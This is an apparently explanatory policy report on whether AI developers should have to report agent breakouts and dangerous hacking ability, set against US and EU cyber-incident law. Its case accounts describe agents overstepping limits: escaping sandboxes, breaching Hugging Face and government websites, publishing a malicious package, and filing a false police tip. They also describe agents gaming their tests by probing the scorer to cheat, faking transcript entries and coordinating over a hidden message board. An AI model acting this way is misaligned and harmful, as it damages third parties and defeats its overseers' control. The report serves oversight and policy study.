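# Mandatory reporting of AI breakouts and dangerous exploit capabilities

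## What would be reported, and why cyber law is the model

A mandatory reporting law requires an organisation to notify a public authority of certain events within a fixed time. The United States and the European Union have passed such laws for cyber incidents, which are roughly break-ins to computer systems and other events that damage or endanger them. In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies entered computer systems that belonged to others. These events were breakouts, in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, acts outside the environment or limits that its operator set. Lawmakers began to ask whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should have a similar reporting duty. The duty could cover breakouts and also dangerous hacking ability that a developer finds in a test, even if the model has done no harm with it.

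In the best-known breakout, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hit Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI published an account of the event, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that any law had required it to. They argue for a duty to report, starting from the premise that developers understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do. A company may also prefer to keep a serious event to itself.

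Cyber law offers a model because it already has the parts that a reporting duty needs: a trigger (the legal description of the event that creates the duty), a reporting clock (the time allowed and when it starts) and an authority that receives the report. A breakout into another company's systems also looks much like ordinary hacking to that company. In October 2026, three US agencies likewise built on existing cybersecurity guidance in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary guide for organisations that train and test AI agents. The agencies were NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency).

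### Agents, sandboxes and tests of hacking ability

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Ordinary software around the model provides the tools. It runs each command the model outputs and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next command. A single system may contain many agents that pass work to one another.

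US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as President Trump ordered on 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Below, "AI" stands for both terms.

Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach during testing or training. It might consist of a few virtual computers with no internet connection, or with a connection that allows only approved traffic. A sandbox can fail because an agent finds a flaw in it or because somebody connected it to the internet by mistake, and the word "breakout" covers both cases.

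Some of these tests measure hacking. The developer gives the agent a piece of software with a flaw, called a vulnerability, and asks it to turn that flaw into an exploit, a working method of gaining access or control. A scoring program then checks whether the attack succeeded. Many vulnerabilities never yield a usable exploit, and finding one that does has traditionally taken skilled people a good deal of time. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet and users cannot protect themselves by installing an update. A model's exploit capability is its measured ability to find vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits.

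Developers often switch off safeguards for such tests. Models sold to the public usually run behind classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block high-risk hacking. A test with the classifiers on would largely measure the classifiers, but the developer wants to know what the model itself can do, since a thief who copied the model would not get the classifiers and a determined user might find a way round them. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, as Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI's researchers had turned off the production classifiers and relied on a sandbox without internet access, which the agents escaped through a zero-day vulnerability.

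The arrangement is inherently risky because it combines a very capable model, often one that nobody outside the company has seen, with few restraints and an instruction to attack something. The sandbox is then the main safeguard. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

### Incident, vulnerability, capability

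A law could require developers to report that an incident happened, that a product has a flaw, or that a model can do something dangerous. A hypothetical case shows how these three kinds of report differ.

Suppose a developer called Larch tests an unreleased model on 100 hacking tasks. The model produces a working exploit in 70 of them, compared with 15 for its predecessor. During one task, an agent built on the model finds a zero-day in a file-transfer program that Larch runs at the edge of its sandbox. A software firm called Quill makes the program. The agent uses the flaw to reach the internet and copies customer records from a water utility.

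The intrusion at the utility is an incident, with a date, a place and a victim. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require a utility it covers to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious enough incident had occurred. This duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, according to the agency's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*. The utility's report would describe an unknown intruder, because the utility has no way of seeing that the intruder was an AI agent from a test at Larch. An AI reporting law would add a second report, from Larch.

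The flaw in Quill's program is a vulnerability, and every Quill customer has it, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Larch would ordinarily tell Quill in private, so that Quill could write a fix before attackers learned of the flaw. A regulator may then become involved. If Quill sells the program in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, requires Quill to report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the deadline for the first warning as 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. A further question is whether an agent that nobody instructed counts as a malicious actor. If the agent had found the flaw in a practice copy of the program and gone no further, Quill would still need to fix it but would have no exploitation to report.

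The jump from 15 tasks to 70 is a capability, and it would be just as real if the agent had never left the sandbox. Nobody has suffered a loss, and Quill's fix will not change the score. No existing cyber report has a natural place for a capability like this. In September 2026, CNA, the Singapore news broadcaster, surveyed US law and found no broad requirement that developers disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet led to concrete harm. If a law did require it, Larch would send a designated agency the test results and explain which safeguards were off, how much time and computing power the agents had, and who has access to the model. The agency could then warn defenders before Larch releases the model or somebody steals it.

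A law that covered only incidents would produce no report from Larch if the sandbox had held, even though the model would be just as capable. A law that covered only vulnerabilities would get one program fixed but leave the government unaware of a model that can probably find more flaws. The reports also differ in how dangerous they are to hold. An attacker who reads about an unpatched vulnerability can exploit it, while a test score gives an attacker no method, though it may well help a competitor. So even if one statute required all three kinds of report, it would probably need different deadlines and secrecy rules for each.

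In all three cases, a report means more than an exchange of useful knowledge. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Developers can share information actively without having any duty to report incidents.

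### The source and the victim

The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* (2024) describes the main American cyber reporting law as a plan to make certain businesses report when they are "victims of cyberattacks". The main difficulty in borrowing from cyber law is that in a breakout, the developer's own system carries out the attack.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. According to a footnote, a control incident originates in the AI system itself, while a cybersecurity incident is aimed at a computer system or the data it holds. Five months earlier, two NIST staff members had proposed a similar division in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which separates attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, from harm that results from the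 use or malfunction of AI. NIST may adopt the division in its standard guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The difference affects a company's incentive to report. CISA presents reporting partly as a service, since the agency can send help to the victim and warn others who might be next. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's network may want help too, but its report is also close to an admission, which regulators and the injured company's lawyers could use against it. Victims of hacking also fear embarrassment and lawsuits, and if they reported freely there would have been little need for CIRCIA. Still, the source of an intrusion has more to lose by reporting than its victim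 does, so a law written for victims may not provide enough protection, or heavy enough penalties, to get the source to report.

The victim can see which of its machines the intruder entered and what it took, but the developer has the agents' instructions, the logs of what they did and the model itself. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena collected outside experts' questions about how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had received, and how their safeguards differed from those on public models. Hugging Face could not have answered these from its own records. A form limited to damage to the reporting company's own systems would therefore miss most of what a developer could report. Under the October guidance, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, voluntary reports to the government should concentrate on the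 agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on the compromised system.

Some breakouts involve no hacking victim. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that make payments, operate physical machinery or contact outsiders without authorisation. An agent with valid access to a company's bank account, for example, could send money to the wrong place without breaking into anything. The definition of an incident in US federal law, which the agencies quote, is a weak foundation for a legal duty to report such cases. It includes violations of "security policies", and an agent that leaves its sandbox presumably violates its developer's. This arguably makes the developer the victim of its own agent, but a developer with a reason to stay silent could read the same words the other way.

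European product law comes closer to the AI case. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in its product, even when the break-in took place on a customer's computer. Cyber law therefore has a precedent for requiring a report from the company whose product was at fault. The precedent is only partial, because Quill sold a program with a flaw that somebody else exploited, whereas Larch built the AI that broke in.

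### What CISA and ENISA can do

CISA and its European counterpart, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), both handle cyber reports, but their power is easy to overestimate.

Congress passed CIRCIA and left CISA, an agency in the US Department of Homeland Security, to write the rule that sets who must report, about what and how. In July 2026 the agency expected to finish the rule that September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Once the rule is in effect, CISA will receive the reports and must make their contents available to appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours.

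The agency also issues binding operational directives, which one of them, *BOD 19-02*, defines as compulsory directions to federal executive departments and agencies. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page lists exceptions for national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A June 2026 directive on security updates, described in the legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), does not apply even to federal contractors. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official named Butera said of the agency's directives that month, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. CISA therefore cannot use a directive to make OpenAI or Anthropic report a breakout. It can recommend that they do, as it, NIST and the NSA did in October. An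 obligation would have to come from a statute, or from a rule that a statute authorises.

In the EU, by contrast, a "directive" is a law that the European Parliament and the Council adopt and each member state then writes into its own legislation. ENISA does not issue directives. It supports EU institutions and national authorities, and since 11 September 2026 it has run the online platform through which manufacturers file reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. It also runs a helpdesk and prepares a report on trends every two years.

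National authorities make most decisions about an individual report. The manufacturer addresses its report to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the country of its main EU establishment, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. The national team assesses the report and passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but in exceptional cases it may delay sharing it for security reasons. The European Commission sets the detailed conditions for such delays. If a manufacturer breaks the rules, national market surveillance authorities investigate and can order corrections.

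## How the breakouts of 2026 came to light

Most of what the public knows about the breakouts of 2026 comes from the companies whose agents were responsible. Victims, journalists and a few outside researchers supplied the rest. The dates matter as much as the damage for a reporting rule, and each case has several: when the agent acted, when its developer noticed, and when the affected organisation, a government and the public each found out.

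### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks that OpenAI used to measure its models' abilities. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents first reached the public internet in this round of tests on 8 July. They found login details of Hugging Face users exposed online and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break into the company between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they stored files in an account at a second company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

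Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 16 July it published a notice about an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed any of its data.

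Just after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's own infrastructure, which agents were by then breaking into. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the alert. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had probably been investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

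OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first entry into Hugging Face, but the message to Hugging Face followed only about a day later. The alert was also partly due to luck, because if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might well have learned of their role from Hugging Face.

There had been earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using a message board that the agents had made out of a server meant for distributing software packages. The same day, other agents used exposed logins to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

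A more obvious warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked out the package server. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, privately told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw on 6 July, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The ordinary process for reporting a vulnerability worked well, but the process for recognising an incident did not. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware at the time of the message board and its significance, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, and says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

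OpenAI names Hugging Face, JFrog, its outside reviewers and the security firm CrowdStrike in its account of the initial response, but does not mention a government agency. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not tell one, since a technical report might leave such contacts out. The clearest notice to any authority came from Hugging Face, which filed a complaint but could not identify the source of the attack.

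### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but had free use of OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

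The main evidence was the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board during the attack period, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

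Wijk and colleagues also question whether the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that a scoring program would read the transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, and they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and it was usually agents with an impossible task that looked for a way to cheat.

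The investigation had narrow limits, most of which OpenAI set or had to agree to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

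The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The questions covered the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. They also did not ask whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, or whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. A government receiving a report would presumably ask those questions early.

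The headline figures are reasonably solid for that board in that week. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap this left, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check its coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

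The analysis of the transcripts was less reliable. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and three people could not read them in six days. They handed much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, and they had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, although all the ones the investigators found were small and obvious trials.

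OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their findings. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to let that worry influence a report.

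### Anthropic's search through its own transcripts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records for similar incidents. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs (each one attempt by a model at one task) in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs had gone wrong, and Anthropic grouped them into three incidents because four of them had affected the same organisation.

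All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Claude was using. No agent needed a zero-day to get out of the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model wrote at some point in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.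 One was a security company's scanner, from which Claude obtained credentials that gave access to more of the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them by the time it published. Neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest incident therefore went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened. Anthropic's post does not mention telling any government.

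Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a poor estimate of how often such runs occur because the search was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI-driven search to get through the material quickly, and it missed a batch of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to its later assessment. The batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's system in January 2026, before any of the first three incidents, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking.

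### Government websites

Most of the cases that came out in the autumn were milder, but many involved governments. In the most serious, an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI apologised that month. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls the incident the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

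OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

On 9 October Anthropic published another set of cases from its transcript review. It had first looked for more incidents as serious as those of July and found none, then broadened the search to less serious ones. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there.

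In the best-documented of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. It was running an automated process that had it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out, and one of those pages was a police request for tips. The writer of the false tip claimed to remember someone in the area who matched a description. According to Geo News, Claude's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not expressly rule out submitting forms. It is therefore debatable whether Claude acted outside the limits its operator had set.

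The police website marked the false tip as spam, so no investigator saw it, and it stayed in police records for more than eleven weeks without their knowledge. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The delay also mattered because Anthropic stopped the automated process only when it discovered the tip, so the process could apparently have produced more false reports for another 72 days.

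Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. The department did not process them because they were all incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Reports differ on the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official for 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which summarises foreign press reports, puts both dates in 2026. The official's version is closer to the source and probably more reliable. Anthropic told the department on 8 October 2026, more than 13 months after the August applications if they were submitted in 2025, or 38 to 68 days after if they were submitted in 2026.

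In its report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, saying that some had asked not to be named. The names came out because the police issued a press release and the State Department answered reporters' questions. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government bodies and notified each of those bodies.

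In Georgia, Claude got around a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts for a statistics project, without touching voter registrations or individual records. Anthropic told the secretary of state's office and the White House in early October. According to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data*, federal officials urged the state office to make the incident public, but it did not. The public learned of it about three weeks later, when Anthropic confirmed the story to Axios. Reporting the incident to the state and federal governments had not been enough to inform the public.

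### Dates and delays

Less is publicly known about Google's case. In September, the company confirmed a May incident that involved its Gemini model and three companies. Accounts differ on how long Google took to confirm it, but based on the months alone, the delay was between 93 and 152 days.

The table gives the dates known as of late October 2026. Where only the month is known, it gives the delay as a range. A dash means a date is missing.

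| Case | Agent acted | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | From act to noticing | From noticing to telling affected party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 21 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached by 30 July) | – | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
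| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | – | – | September | 182–242 days | – |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | – | September | – | – |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 10 September | September | – | 84 days from the act itself |
| Anthropic, 19 visa forms | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | About 13 months | 1–2 weeks |
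| Anthropic, one visa form | May | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | 4–5 months | 1–2 weeks |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic, Georgia vote counts | – | – | Early October | Early October | Late October | – | – |

In every case with enough dates to compare the two delays, the developer took much longer to notice the incident than to tell the affected party. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to be told about a false tip, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. A deadline counted from discovery would not have shortened those 72 days. Once developers knew, they were slowest to give notice in the mildest cases. Anthropic took three days to contact the companies that Claude had hacked and nine to contact the police. Anthropic set that order of priority itself, and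 it was perhaps a sensible one.

The Hugging Face case has the shortest delay partly because it was large and disruptive. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that was monitoring its systems, and others set off an alarm at OpenAI. The case involving a single form on a government website included no such attack and set off no such alarm.

The number of incidents in 2026 depends on what is counted. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, the Los Angeles Times noted. Anthropic sorted its October cases into four types of behaviour. Neither figure is a count of break-ins. The Hugging Face attack is one incident if counted by investigation, at least three if counted by the outside parties whose accounts or systems the agents used, and about 700 if counted by the agents that took part. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs and three organisations,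 but the malicious package alone ran on 15 systems. The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic describe five cases of unauthorised entry into other people's systems during hacking tests, one at OpenAI and four at Anthropic, if each investigation counts as one incident. That total excludes Google's case and everything that happened on government websites.

### Who noticed

All of Anthropic's known break-ins came to light because somebody reread old transcripts. The discoveries also depended on one another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, preparing transcripts for METR turned up the January incident, and most of the October cases emerged as the same review widened. OpenAI's prompt disclosure in July therefore helped people with no connection to Hugging Face. Without it, a malicious package that ran on 15 systems might still be an unexplained event in a few companies' logs.

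A search of this kind is possible only if the company has kept the transcripts and chooses to look. It can also miss incidents outside its scope. Anthropic's first scan covered hacking tests that should have had no internet connection, so it did not cover the agent that wrote to the Philadelphia police. That agent was doing a different task, on a connection that Anthropic had deliberately left open.

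Outsiders found other cases but had trouble identifying whose agents they were. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent but could not name its developer. Outside researchers found agents linked to OpenAI on DseWiki, a German site. Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website, and The Insider describes the agents responsible only as presumably connected to OpenAI. Outsiders can also miss an intrusion altogether, as both companies that Anthropic reached in July had.

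The developer is usually the only party that could count the cases, and members of Congress have tried to obtain the number. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, or whether it had disclosed any of those events to a government body, an affected party or the public. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three July incidents were the only ones. The January incident shows that they were not, but it does not resolve the letter's other questions.

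## How US cyber-incident reporting works, and what it misses

If the main US cyber reporting law had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face would probably have had to tell the government that someone had broken into its systems, but OpenAI would not have had to say that the intruders were its agents.

Congress passed CIRCIA, the cyber-incident reporting law, in March 2022, but its reporting duties are not yet in force because CISA has not issued the final rule. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Anyone else can report voluntarily through an online form, which officials estimate takes about 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

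Two texts show what the duty would look like. The statute is in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, and the draft rule of April 2024 is in CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The final rule may well be narrower than the draft, but it has to stay within the statute.

### Who would have to report

The statute requires reports only from "covered entities", which must be in a critical infrastructure sector. A presidential directive lists 16 of these sectors, including energy, healthcare, financial services and information technology. According to National Law Review (2026), most companies operate in at least one.

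Under the draft, an organisation in one of the sectors can become a covered entity through its size or its activities. The size test covers any organisation too large to count as a small business under federal standards. The cut-off depends on the industry, and the Congressional Research Service gives a range of 100 to 1,500 employees or, where the standard is financial, $2.5 million to $47 million a year.

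The activity test brings in some smaller organisations, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. An information technology company meets the test if it knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government, or if it maintains certain kinds of sensitive software, such as programs with privileged access to a network. The draft has no criterion specifically for AI developers, although a large one would pass the size test.

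CISA estimated that the two tests together would cover 316,244 entities.

### From the incident to the subpoena

A covered entity must report a "substantial" cyber incident that it experiences. The draft defines a cyber incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually jeopardises an information system or the information on it. It is substantial if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects the safety and resilience of operations, or disrupts the entity's ability to do business. Unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or the entity's supply chain also counts, even without those effects.

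None of this requires a human attacker, and the draft covers those three effects "regardless of cause". But it excludes attacks carried out in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, such as when a company hires people to test its defences.

The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours after the organisation reasonably believes it occurred, which is the shortest deadline the statute allows CISA to set. An organisation that pays a ransom has 24 hours to report the payment, even if the attack itself was too minor to require a report.

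The report must describe the affected systems, the dates the incident began and was discovered, the flaws the intruder exploited, the defences in place and anything that identifies those responsible. The organisation only has to supply the information it has. It must then send updates promptly whenever it learns something substantial, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. It must also keep logs, samples of malicious software and other evidence for at least two years after its last required report.

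CISA can act against an organisation for failing to report only if news reports or other information give the agency's director reason to believe that a covered entity has done so. The director can then ask the entity for information and, after 72 hours without an adequate answer, issue a subpoena. If the entity ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The U.S. Code sets no fine for the missed report itself. It does favour organisations that report on time, by exempting their reports from freedom-of-information requests and restricting regulators' use of them. By contrast, CISA may pass information it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors.

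### Cost, breadth and the wait for a final rule

CISA estimated that the draft rule would cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government the rest. It expected 210,525 reports in that time, or about two for every three covered entities. Industry's share averages roughly $4,400 per entity over the eleven years. The largest part is the cost of becoming familiar with the rule, ahead of keeping records and writing reports. Industry's cost therefore depends more on how many organisations the rule covers than on how many of them are attacked.

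Breadth was also among industry's main complaints. According to the legal alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), commenters objected that the draft covered too many companies and would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents. They also said it demanded too much sensitive information from victims and did too little to align with other reporting rules.

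The complaint about duplication has some merit. CISA counted more than three dozen existing federal requirements to report cyber incidents. About 72,000 defence contractors, nearly a quarter of the covered entities, already report to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Under the draft, a company could file a single report with another agency, but only if that agency's requirements were substantially similar and the agency had an agreement with CISA.

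The objections to cost and breadth would matter much less for a rule about AI breakouts, because there are few frontier developers, but the worry about trivial reports would matter more. Anthropic's widened search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a duty to report every odd action in a collection that large would make the serious cases hard to find.

CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It had planned public meetings for March and April to hear more criticism of the draft, but postponed them because Homeland Security funding lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The meetings had ended by early July.

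CISA's questions for those meetings suggest where the rule might change. The agency asked whether to alter or drop the size test, which incidents should not count as substantial, and how to treat open-source code and code repositories (Mondaq, 2026). Covington warned in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the final text could materially affect the scope of the reporting duty. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

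CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. It was still pending on 11 November, with its final provisions and effective date unknown (MeriTalk, 2026). National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027.

### The Hugging Face attack under the draft rule

The table applies the draft as if it had been in force in July 2026. It covers Hugging Face as the victim, OpenAI as the source of the attack, and the damage that OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI's own systems. It also covers an escape that harms no outsider. In this milder version of the hypothetical Larch case, the agent reaches the internet through Quill's program and then stops.

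| Element | Hugging Face, as victim | OpenAI, as source of that attack | OpenAI, for break-ins to its own systems | Larch, for the harmless escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a critical infrastructure sector | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Meets the size or activity test | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Depends on its size and customers |
| Actual danger to a system | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face | Yes | Only to its own server |
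| Substantial | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably not |
| Reporting company experienced it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report | Probably | No | Arguable | Probably not |

The main doubt is whether Hugging Face would be a covered entity. It might fall below the size threshold, depending on which industry's threshold applied, but it would still be covered if it knowingly supplied a service to a federal agency. The final rule could also include or exclude it, since CISA's question about repositories concerned organisations like Hugging Face, which hosts models and code.

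The attack itself would easily qualify, since the theft of credentials and private repositories is a substantial loss of confidentiality by any ordinary reading.

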